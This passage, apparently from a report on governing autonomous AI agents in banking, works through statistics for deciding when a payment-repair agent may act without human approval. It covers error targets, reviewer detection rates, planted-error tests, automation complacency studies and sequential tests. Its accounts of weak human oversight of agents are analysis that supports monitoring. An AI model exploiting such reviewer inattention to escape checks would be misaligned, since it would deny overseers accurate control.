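| The proposal covers only the activity that the system has demonstrated | Yes, if the bank has written down the permission |

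The strictness of the ban on severe corrections depends on the length of the window. Suppose the invented agent makes a severe error in one repair in 1,600, and reviewers catch 60% of these errors. That means an average of 0.75 severe corrections a day, so the agent has a 47% chance of passing a one-day window and about a 2% chance of passing a five-day one. An agent ten times as reliable would still have a 78% chance of failing a 20-day window. A bank that wanted to promote its agent would be tempted to choose a short window, even though a long one provides better evidence. The bank can avoid this problem by setting a maximum error rate and requiring enough cases to show that the agent is below it.

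IDC illustrates its approach with an agent that handled 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days. Staff changed 15, all of them low-value adjustments, so they agreed with the agent 98.8% of the time. Agreement can differ from accuracy, because any error that staff missed counts in the agent's favour. The sample is also too small to show a severe-error rate as low as one in 1,600. IDC regards a sustained fall in corrections as the strongest available evidence for automation, though corrections also fall when reviewers stop paying attention.

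### Three ways to set the target

A bank could require the agent to match the human error rate. IDC uses a human baseline for customer service and IT operations, and the idea is easy to explain to customers. In payment repair, the fair comparison is with the whole process the agent replaces. If one employee used to make each repair and another checked it, the bank needs to know how many errors got past both, which it may never have measured.

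Even an agent that beats the old process may do worse alone than it does now with a reviewer. If reviewers catch 60% of severe errors and introduce none, two and a half times as many will get through as soon as they stop reviewing. Equal error rates also don't mean equal harm, because an agent repeats the same mistakes.

Another approach is to derive the maximum error rate from the bank's loss appetite, the amount it is willing to lose from an activity in a year. Suppose the invented bank accepts £2 million a year in losses from payment repair, and a severe error costs £4,000 on average. That allows 500 severe errors in the 500,000 repairs it makes over 250 working days, or one in 1,000. If the number of repairs doubled, the same appetite would allow only one in 2,000. The method's weakness is that it permits losses the bank could have prevented cheaply.

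The remaining option compares the cost of review with the loss it prevents. Lonkar gives a general version of the rule, in which review is worthwhile only if its cost plus the expected loss that remains afterwards is less than the expected loss without it. If reviewers catch a fixed share of severe errors and introduce none, the break-even error rate is:

cost of one review ÷ (share of severe errors caught × cost of a severe error)

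At the invented bank, a review costs £1.50 and catches 60% of severe errors, each of which costs £4,000. Reviews break even when the severe error rate is £1.50 ÷ (0.6 × £4,000), which is 0.0625%, or one severe error in 1,600 repairs.

The daily totals confirm this. Reviewing 2,000 repairs costs £3,000. At one severe error in 1,600, the agent makes an average of 1.25 severe errors a day. Reviewers stop 0.75 a day on average, which saves £3,000. Review saves more than it costs only if the agent's severe error rate is higher than this. The invented bank adopts one in 1,600 as its target because it is stricter than the one in 1,000 derived from its loss appetite.

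### How far to trust the break-even rate

The break-even rate is sensitive to the detection rate, which the bank has to measure. If reviewers caught 90% of severe errors, the break-even rate would be one in 2,400. If they caught only 30%, it would be one in 800, so careless reviewing makes it easier to justify removing approval. This is partly reasonable, because a check that catches few errors is worth little, but the bank should first ask whether it could improve the check. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they introduced a severe error into one correct repair in 10,000, the break-even rate would be about one in 1,260.

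The formula also compares only two options, reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same all-or-nothing result when errors do not spread. When unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions, the best choice in its model is to review about a fifth of actions, even if the expected harm from each action is only a third of the cost of a review. These figures are illustrative and come from a conceptual model, not from real agents.

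A partial check may be better than checking everything or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers drafts in which each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked everything or nothing, and switched near that rate. But in a test that fixed the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of errors and three caught 48%, so the reviewers were wrong to treat partial checks as worthless.

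Suppose a quick check of the country and the payee's name costs the invented bank 30p and catches 30% of severe errors. The check would pay for itself if the severe error rate were above one in 4,000. If the agent's true rate were one in 2,500, the bank could drop the full review and still have good reason to keep the quick check.

Removing approval may also be less valuable than it seems. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Where checking takes much less time than doing the work, an AI tool is worth using even if people review everything. If an employee needs five minutes to repair a payment and one minute to check the agent's repair, the bank saves four fifths of the labour before it removes any approval.

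### One £5 million loss

The £4,000 in the calculation is an average, so a single very large loss can raise it. Suppose the permission had no value limit, and one in every 1,000 severe errors sent £5 million to an account from which the bank recovered nothing. The average cost of a severe error would rise to about £9,000, and the break-even rate would fall to about one severe error in 3,600 repairs. An agent that made one in 2,000 would meet the original target but miss the new one by a wide margin.

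The bank might not discover this from its own history. There is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 past severe errors would include none that cost £5 million, and in that case the bank would still calculate an average cost of £4,000. At the target rate, the agent would take 800 working days, or more than three years, to make 1,000 severe errors.

Even a correct average gives one loss of £5 million the same weight as 1,250 losses of £4,000. A bank can absorb the smaller losses over several years, but the large one comes all at once and may attract scrutiny from the bank's supervisor.

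The permission's £10,000 limit prevents any single payment from causing a £5 million loss, so the invented bank can keep its target error rate of one in 1,600 for payments within the limit and continue to approve larger ones individually. But a fault that affects many payments could still cause a loss that large. If the agent misread an ambiguous place name in 60 payments a day, each worth £10,000, and the bank recovered nothing, its losses would pass £5 million on the ninth working day. The £3 million daily limit would not stop this, because the wrong payments would total only £600,000 a day.

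If the bank relied on complaints that took 20 working days to arrive, it would lose £12 million before it heard of the problem. It therefore needs a second limit, in pounds, on how much one fault can lose before someone finds it. A limit of £1.2 million would give the bank two working days to find the fault.

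## Checking that reviewers would have caught the errors

Suppose that over four working days, reviewers at the invented bank catch three severe errors in the agent's 8,000 repairs. The agent may have made five, of which they caught 60%, or 20, of which they caught 15%. The log shows three errors either way, but five would just meet the target of one severe error in 1,600 repairs, while 20 would be four times as many as the target allows.

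Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their promotion rule, writing that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and occasionally planting errors to test it, but the formula that decides promotion includes neither. Inattention can help an agent qualify, because the rule requires the correction rate to fall over time. If the detection rate (the share of the agent's real errors that reviewers catch) fell from 60% to 15%, reviewers would correct 75% fewer errors even if the agent had not improved.

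Many organisations depend on evidence of this kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems studied by Pan and colleagues relied primarily on human evaluation. The FSB suggests in its consultation report that institutions investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's proposals without changes. Consistent approval is a sensible warning sign, but a careful reviewer of a very good agent would also approve almost everything. EthicAI, a British firm that sells independent assessments of AI, objects in its *Response to Consultation* that the FSB names the right standard for oversight but gives no test for it.

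### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it is usually right. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review suggestions also hold for autonomous actions. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to what a bank's reviewers do.

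Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger test. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been approving them quickly from the start.

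The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes would not harm their own projects. A bank's reviewers are trained and answer for their decisions, so 13.6% is a poor forecast of their performance. The decline over a session is more worrying, because each of the five reviewers at the invented bank would see 400 proposals a day.

In everyday use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove inattention by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a few large proposals than at a stream of small ones. (Plans also leave more room for differences of taste.)

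Experienced users' greater reliance on automatic approval is also ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of an earlier Anthropic study, notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some of these users may only be changing the settings to suit a preference for more independence. Neither this trend nor the rise in interruptions, from 5% to about 9% according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, measures how many errors these users miss.

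In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers miss errors. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not expose. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done.

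Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. Similarly, a payment reviewer could open the customer's file and confirm the payee's name, but miss a wrong bank code because they never compared it. Asking reviewers how sure they were wouldn't help either, because in 79% of the misses for which participants rated their confidence, they gave it four or five out of five.

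Participants were more alert just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer who catches a bad payment may be more careful only briefly.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

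### Planting errors

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), success in catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and what the overseer can do about them. All three differ between organisations, so a bank has to measure its own detection rate.

The most direct method is to plant errors. A team separate from the reviewers prepares payments with faulty repairs, puts them in the review queue at random times and counts how many the reviewers correct or reject. If the reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%, at 95% confidence. At five a day, planting 100 errors would take 20 working days.

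A planted error must never become a real payment. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the tester's screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A bank can likewise create cases that exist only on the review screen, with no payment instruction behind them. This is safer than putting a faulty instruction into the live system and relying on a filter, which may fail. The bank should tell reviewers that a case was planted immediately after their verdict, before they telephone a customer about it. It should also leave planted cases out of the agent's track record.

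Planted errors can easily be more obvious than real ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. A bank could therefore get almost any detection rate by choosing which errors to plant. Suppose that half of the invented bank's planted errors are wrong countries, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are plausible but wrong bank codes, of which they catch 30%. The measured detection rate is then 60%. If four fifths of the agent's real errors are wrong bank codes and the rest are wrong countries, the true rate is 42%.

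The best models for planted errors are real ones, especially those that reviewers missed and customers later reported, though these leave out errors that nobody ever found. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Litvak noted that nobody knows how such errors compare with those in real papers. All seven errors that every system missed were ones where Litvak had deleted information. The equivalent in payment repair is a skipped fraud check, so a bank that planted only wrong details would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing step.

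Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. At the target error rate, each of the five reviewers would meet a severe error about once every four working days. Planting five errors a day would add one per reviewer per day, so each reviewer would see five times as many as before. This may keep them alert, which is good for customers, but the measured detection rate would then overstate the rate in the months before planting began. One participant in the programming study suspected a trap after failing a task and checked the later ones more thoroughly.

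### Second reviews, complaints and review times

In a blind second review, another employee repairs a random sample of payments without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people make an independent judgement before they see an AI's answer, and cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when shown a wrong AI answer. If the second review reveals ten errors in the agent's proposals and the first reviewer had caught six of them, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 60%.

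This test uses real errors, so it is more realistic than planting them, but severe errors are rare. If one repair in 1,600 has a severe error, a sample of 100 repairs a day would take 160 working days on average to include ten. At five minutes a repair, reviewing that sample would take more than eight hours of work a day. Blind review is therefore better suited to common minor errors, although reviewers who catch those may still miss severe ones.

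The estimate is also too high if both reviewers tend to catch the same errors. Anthropic's experiment shows the size of this bias in one case, because the number of dangerous commands is known. The automated check blocked 937 commands, and testers had refused 137 of those. A bank that used the automated check as its second reviewer would therefore have put the testers' detection rate at 14.6%, close to the true 13.6%. Using the testers as the second reviewer would have put the automated check's detection rate at 96%, when the true rate was 89%. Neither estimate would have counted the 110 commands that both the testers and the automated check missed.

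A bank can reduce shared blind spots by using second reviewers who work differently. In Litvak's test, the best AI system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could create a lot of work for a bank. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also challenged 10% of the correct ratings. At that rate, a second reviewer who saw all 2,000 daily repairs would raise about 200 false alarms a day, and the bank would have to settle each one before counting any errors.

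Later complaints and reconciliations provide another check, which does not depend on any reviewer's attention. If reviewers caught six severe errors in a period and customers or other banks later reported three that the reviewers had approved, the detection rate was at most six out of nine, or 67%. The true rate may be much lower because some errors go unreported, and the bank has to wait weeks for the reports. The figure is still useful for testing the other methods. If planted errors suggest a detection rate of 90% and complaints suggest at most 67%, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

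Review times are the easiest evidence to collect, because the system can log them for every payment. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. If an employee at the invented bank approves a hundred payments in a row at four seconds each, the times are enough to show that the employee did not check them. But a long review may only mean that the employee was interrupted, and reviewers who know about the timer can wait before they click, so the bank can't calculate a detection rate from review times.

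### From errors caught to errors made

Once the bank has a detection rate, it can estimate how many errors the agent really made:

real errors ≈ errors caught ÷ detection rate

Suppose the invented bank's reviewers catch six severe errors in eight working days, or 16,000 repairs. Counting only those errors, the rate is about one in 2,700 repairs, comfortably better than the target. But if reviewers catch 60% of errors, the agent probably made about ten, and four of them reached customers. Its real error rate is then about one in 1,600, which leaves no margin.

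| Detection rate | Real severe errors, if reviewers caught 6 | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 | One in 2,400 |
| 60% | 10 | One in 1,600 |
| 40% | 15 | One in 1,070 |
| 13.6% | About 44 | One in 360 |

*To Err Is Human* (2025) is a real parallel, in which researchers used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. It also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted, and they concluded that its count of real mistakes was probably too low. The formula would put the true number in those 60 papers at about 440, if the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones.

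That study also shows why a bank should confirm each correction before using the formula. If the researchers had divided all 316 flags by 60%, they would have estimated more than 520 mistakes, because the calculation would have scaled up the false alarms too.

This estimate of the agent's errors depends partly on chance. If the agent made ten errors and reviewers had a 60% chance of catching each, they would catch exactly six only a quarter of the time, though they would catch between four and eight about 90% of the time. The detection rate is also uncertain. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, six detected errors could mean the agent made anywhere from about nine to 12, even before accounting for chance in how many were caught.

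The formula doesn't help when reviewers have caught nothing, because zero divided by any detection rate is zero. A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers are less likely to catch errors. If the agent made five severe errors and reviewers had a 60% chance of catching each, they would have a 1% chance of missing all five. If they had a 13.6% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all five would be 48%.

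### The argument from weak review

If reviewers catch few errors, a bank might reasonably ask why it pays for the review. In August 2026 Anthropic acted on a version of this argument by making the automated check the default for several of its plans, so users no longer have to approve each action. Besides the experiment, it cited real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may also have differed in their tasks.

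The argument has some force for the invented bank too. Its reviewers caught six errors in 16,000 repairs, which is just enough for the review to break even, whether they caught nearly all the errors or only a few. The bank can therefore work out whether its current review pays for itself without knowing the detection rate.

Weak review is a good reason to change the review, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe to run alone, because it also makes the agent's track record less trustworthy. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the six they caught in eight days imply just over 300 errors a year. Without review, these would cost about £1.25 million, which is within the £2 million that the bank is willing to lose. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the same six imply almost 1,400 errors a year and losses of £5.5 million. The review is no better value in this second case, but the agent makes far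 too many errors to act without any check.

Anthropic's results fit this conclusion, because the company replaced a weak check with a stronger one and did not test having no check at all. Human approval would have added little to the automated check, since testers refused only six commands that it allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its check is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Every payment to another bank leaves the bank's own systems, and one with the wrong bank code looks much like any other. A bank that wanted to replace its reviewers with software would first have to test the software on planted payment errors.

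The bank could also improve human review by regularly showing reviewers their results, as Dissanayake and colleagues did between rounds, though practice may explain part of the improvement they saw. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The bank could also ask people to approve fewer, more consequential things. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank where an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and analysts approve each one before it takes effect, so a single approval covers many transactions.

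A weak review can also have legal consequences. EthicAI points to draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that treats a decision as solely automated if the human involvement is only nominal. For credit and similar decisions, the customer would then have a right to contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. A lender whose staff approved every refusal without reading it could have to provide these safeguards even though a person had signed each one.

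Improving review does not make the bank's earlier record more reliable. If the invented bank raised its detection rate from 15% to 60% in June, it could not apply the new rate to the errors that reviewers caught in May. It could check May's record by having someone redo a random sample of that month's approved repairs blind, if it had kept the files as they were at the time. Otherwise it should restart the count from June.

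## Deciding how many clean actions are enough

Suppose the invented bank's agent makes 100 repairs in a row without a severe error. Its observed error rate is zero, but its true error rate may be higher. An agent that sent one payment in 50 to the wrong account would still get through 100 repairs without an error about 13% of the time. The bank needs to know the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced this record.

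### The rule of three

If the agent's severe error rate is p, each repair has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. If errors are independent of each other, the probability that n repairs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 actions, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A run of 1,000 clean repairs therefore rules out error rates above about 0.3%, in the sense that an agent with a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20.

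Any error in the record raises the bound, as the table shows.

| Actions | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 4.66% (1 in 21) | 6.16% (1 in 16) |
| 1,000 | 0.30% (1 in 334) | 0.47% (1 in 211) | 0.63% (1 in 159) |
| 10,000 | 0.030% (1 in 3,340) | 0.047% (1 in 2,110) | 0.063% (1 in 1,590) |
| 30,000 | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% (1 in 6,320) | 0.021% (1 in 4,770) |

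Drug safety researchers have used the rule for decades, because trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects. When a trial reports no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect never seen in the trials look more common than it is. Similarly, a bound of 3% after 100 clean repairs means that 100 repairs are too few to rule out a 3% error rate, not that the agent gets 3% wrong.

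The best-known use of the formula outside medicine is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

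### What published thresholds can show

IDC does not say how many cases are enough, so the best guide to its view is its invoice example. Staff corrected 15 of 1,240 cases, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 2.0%, which is a reasonably precise estimate of how often they change the agent's work. None of the 15 errors was severe, so the upper bound on the severe error rate is 0.24%. At 1,240 cases every 90 days, the record is compatible with about 12 severe errors a year. Whether that matters depends on the invoices, but the agent in IDC's example declares itself ready without mentioning the possibility of severe errors.

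IDC also suggests trial periods, such as 30 days for reconciling accounts at the end of an accounting period and 90 days for screening job applicants. A required number of cases is a better standard, because trials of the same length produce different amounts of evidence at different banks. In 30 working days, a bank with 20 repairs a day would collect 600 cases, enough to rule out a severe error rate of one in 200. The invented bank would collect 60,000, enough to rule out one in 20,000.

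IDC values a falling correction rate most. Driverless car companies report a similar measure, how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four levels of autonomy for AI agents that help release software, with a numerical test for each promotion. The last column below is the 95% upper bound for an agent that only just passes.

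| Promotion | Test | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 28% wrong |
| From approval to acting alone within limits | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions | 20% rejected |
| To acting alone with a kill switch and continuous audit | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | 10% failed, 3% in violation |

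The second promotion is the first to remove human approval. An agent whose proposals people would reject 15% of the time has a 22% chance of passing the test for that promotion. Even an agent with 50 approvals out of 50 could have a true rejection rate of almost 6%. The invented bank would collect 50 repairs in 12 minutes. At that pace, a 3% violation rate would mean about 60 violations in an eight-hour day.

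These thresholds are more defensible in software than they would be in payments. The second promotion, for example, lets the agent withdraw a new version that is reaching no more than 20% of users, which itself undoes a mistake. But the case study gives little reason to trust the thresholds. Its agent moved up after the second and fourth weeks, and its results are partly simulated. Over the whole trial, people overrode 12.6% of the agent's decisions according to the results table, or 14.3% according to the text. Both figures are above the 10% that the second promotion allows, though the agent may have done better in the weeks that counted toward it.

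### The number for payment repair

The invented bank's target is one severe error in 1,600 repairs. If reviewers caught every error, the bank would need 4,792 clean repairs to show that the agent meets this target, which is less than two and a half days' work.

However, the reviewers catch only 60% of severe errors. An agent with exactly the target error rate would produce a caught error only once in about 2,670 repairs, so the bank needs about 8,000 repairs with no caught error, or four days' work. The 60% detection rate is an estimate based on 100 planted errors. If the bank used 50%, the low end of the estimated range, it would need about 9,600 repairs. It also has to wait until each repair is old enough to count as clean.

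The agent from the earlier example, with six caught errors in 16,000 repairs, would not qualify. After correction for the detection rate, the upper bound on its error rate is about one in 810, twice the target rate. The bank would have to improve the agent and start a new count.

The choice of formula also changes the number slightly. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, mainly uses an approximation called the Wilson interval and reserves the exact Clopper-Pearson method for formal guarantees. The figures here use Clopper-Pearson, which requires about 4,800 clean repairs if reviewers are perfect, while the Wilson interval would require about 4,330. The bank should name its formula in advance so that no one can later choose the one that gives the answer they want.

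A rule that allows no errors is simple, but many good agents would fail it. With perfect reviewers, an agent twice as reliable as the target has only a 22% chance of completing 4,792 clean repairs, and an agent ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. The bank could instead allow up to two severe errors in a larger sample of 10,073 repairs. An agent exactly at the target would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance would rise to 39% for the agent twice as reliable and 97% for the agent ten times as reliable. The larger sample takes five days instead of two and a half, which seems worthwhile. The bank must choose its plan before it sees the results, however. If it set out to collect 4,792 clean repairs, found an error and then switched to the larger plan, it would give the agent two chances to pass.

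### Errors that come in batches

These figures depend on errors being independent and on the agent, its work and the definition of failure staying the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that classical reliability formulas do not transfer directly to AI agents, because agents have no fixed set of tasks, fixed environment or single definition of failure. A narrow permission with a fixed definition of a severe error partly provides these conditions, but it cannot make the errors independent.

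The industrial sampling plans in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* also assume that defects occur randomly and independently. If one defect in an item may share a cause with others, the standard recommends counting the item once, as good or bad. A payment with a wrong country and a wrong bank code should likewise count as one error. But if the same fault affects many payments, the errors still aren't independent, even when each payment is counted once.

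Suppose the payments fall into groups of 20 similar cases, such as payments to the same foreign bank, and that errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2. Roughly, this means that if one payment in the group is wrong, each of the other 19 has a one in five chance of being wrong as well. A wrong payment therefore has 3.8 wrong companions on average, and errors come in batches of about 4.8. The general formula for groups of m cases with correlation r is:

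multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

At the same overall error rate, batches of 4.8 errors are 4.8 times as rare as single errors would be, so the bank has to watch 4.8 times as many repairs to be equally sure of seeing a batch. This raises its requirement from 8,000 to about 38,000 repairs, or 19 working days. The figure is cautious, because a smaller multiplier is enough for a clean record if some batches are much larger than others. Reviewers might also catch a batch more easily than a single error because they have several chances, although a reviewer who misses one wrong bank code will probably miss the next four.

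With a correlation of 1, each group of 20 repairs would succeed or fail as a whole and count as one repair. The bank would then need about 160,000 repairs, or 80 working days. A correlation this high is quite realistic for faults in an agent's instructions or reference data. The bank can estimate the correlation from minor errors, which are common enough to show a pattern, but severe errors may cluster differently.

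To do any of this, the bank needs a log that records which payments were alike and what went wrong with each. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor for driverless cars that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log recorded that the monitor had failed but not how, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to use the data cautiously. Salako and Muhammad also concede that independence between successive decisions is "only approximate, at best".

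### Checking the record every day

The 5% risk of promoting an agent that is no better than the target applies when the manager decides from one calculation on a date fixed in advance. Checking the figures every evening doesn't change that risk, but promoting the agent as soon as they look good raises it, because each check is another chance for an inadequate agent to pass by luck.

Suppose an agent's true error rate is exactly one in 1,600 and reviewers catch every error. If the bank recalculates the upper bound at the end of each day and promotes the agent the first time the bound is below the target, the agent has about a 13% chance of promotion within 20 days. If the bank kept checking indefinitely, the bound would eventually fall below the target by chance, and the bank would promote the agent.

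Restarting the count after each severe error is worse. If the bank does this while requiring a clean run of 4,792 repairs, the same agent would complete one after about 30,400 repairs on average, which takes 15 working days. IDC bans severe corrections "during the measurement window" but doesn't prevent a bank from opening a new window after each failed one.

The easiest solution is for the bank to fix the number of repairs in advance and decide only once the agent has completed them. The alternative is a method designed for repeated checks, such as the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two error rates, one the bank could not accept and one it would be happy with, and keeps a running score of which fits the record better.

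Suppose the invented bank considers a severe error rate of one in 1,600 repairs unacceptable and a rate of one in 8,000 good. It accepts a 5% risk of promoting an agent with the unacceptable rate and a 5% risk of rejecting one with the good rate. The score starts at zero. Each clean repair adds 0.0005, so a full day of them adds 1. Each severe error subtracts 1.61, the natural logarithm of five, because an agent with the unacceptable rate is five times as likely to make one. The bank promotes the agent if the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the score falls to −2.94.

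A flawless agent passes after about 5,900 repairs, and each severe error adds about 3,200 to the number needed. An agent that makes two errors on its first day ends the day at about −2.2 and stays in the test, but a third error the next morning would probably end the test. On average, the test takes about 8,900 repairs to promote or reject an agent with the good error rate and about 5,200 for one with the bad rate. A fixed sample with the same two risks would need about 14,600 repairs and allow four errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, all these repair counts rise by two thirds.

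*AgentAssay* adapts Wald's test to check with fewer runs whether a change has made an agent worse, because each run can cost up to a dollar. For a bank, the test saves only a few days of staff review. The greater benefit is that everyone can use the rule to work out in advance how another error would affect the decision.

Wald's test requires the bank to follow its stopping rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the bank stops, for whatever reason. They work like a bet in which the bank stakes an imaginary £1 that the agent's error rate is below one in 1,600. With the same two rates as above, each clean day multiplies the stake by about 2.7 and each severe error divides it by five. The bank promotes the agent if the stake reaches £20. If the agent's true error rate is one in 1,600 or worse, the odds never favour the bank, and the chance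 of the stake ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. With a clean record, the stake reaches £20 in three days, or about 6,000 repairs. A single check on a fixed date would need only 4,800, but the newer method lets the manager check the results every evening and act on them.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* correctly adds that such a bet does not assume independence, but this advantage is easy to overrate. The bet protects the bank against an agent whose chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never falls below the target. It gives less protection against an agent that is almost flawless for a week and then misdirects 60 payments in a morning, because three clean days may fall between two batches of errors.

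A related tool, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the error rate after every action, such that the whole series of ranges contains the true rate with 95% probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, gives a simple version. After n actions the range extends on either side of the observed rate by:

√(ln(2/dₙ) ÷ 2n), where dₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²n²)

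The formula divides the 5% risk among all the possible checks, giving less to each later one. It is valid but would be useless to the invented bank, which would need about 51 million clean repairs, or a century's work, to bring the range below one in 1,600. The tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) would need about 8.8 million, or almost 18 years. Both rely on a general inequality that allows for as much random variation as a yes-or-no outcome can have, and rare errors vary far less. Both formulas work well for error rates of 10% or 20%. A bank whose supplier offers "anytime-valid" monitoring should ask how many clean actions it would take to show that the agent meets the bank's target.

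Banks have few examples to follow. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on systems that make risk decisions, found that nobody had yet applied these methods to the evidence organisations use to govern AI.

### What the bank believed beforehand

The probability that an agent is good enough depends on both its record and the share of good agents among the candidates. An upper bound on the error rate reflects only the record, so it doesn't give this probability, although people often read it that way. If 90 of 100 candidate agents make one severe error in 16,000 repairs and the other ten make one in 1,600, about 67 of the good agents and 0.5 of the bad ones will have clean records after 4,792 repairs. An agent with a clean record is then 99% likely to be good. If only ten of the 100 were good to begin with, about seven good agents and between four and five bad ones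 would have clean records, and an agent with the same clean record would be 62% likely to be good.

Bayesian statistics makes this dependence explicit. Before seeing the record, the bank states how likely it considers each possible error rate (the prior), and then it uses the record to update these probabilities. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compared this approach with approval based on the raw success rate, using AI systems that control simulated landings. Near the pass mark, the Bayesian test was much more cautious because it accounted for the small number of trials.

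The difficulty is choosing the prior. One way to express ignorance is to treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For a clean record, the number of repairs this requires differs from the rule of three by only one. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 100%. It needs only about 3,070 clean repairs to reach the same target, over a third fewer, although both priors are meant to add no information.

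Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system has reached its engineering goal. The calculation then uses the least favourable complete prior that fits those beliefs. Zhao and colleagues, who use this method, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question with the goal of a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. An assessor who started out 90% confident that the car had met this goal needed 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who started out 10% confident needed 476 million.

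The table applies the same formula to the invented bank, assuming that the goal is at most one severe error in 16,000 repairs and that reviewers catch every error.

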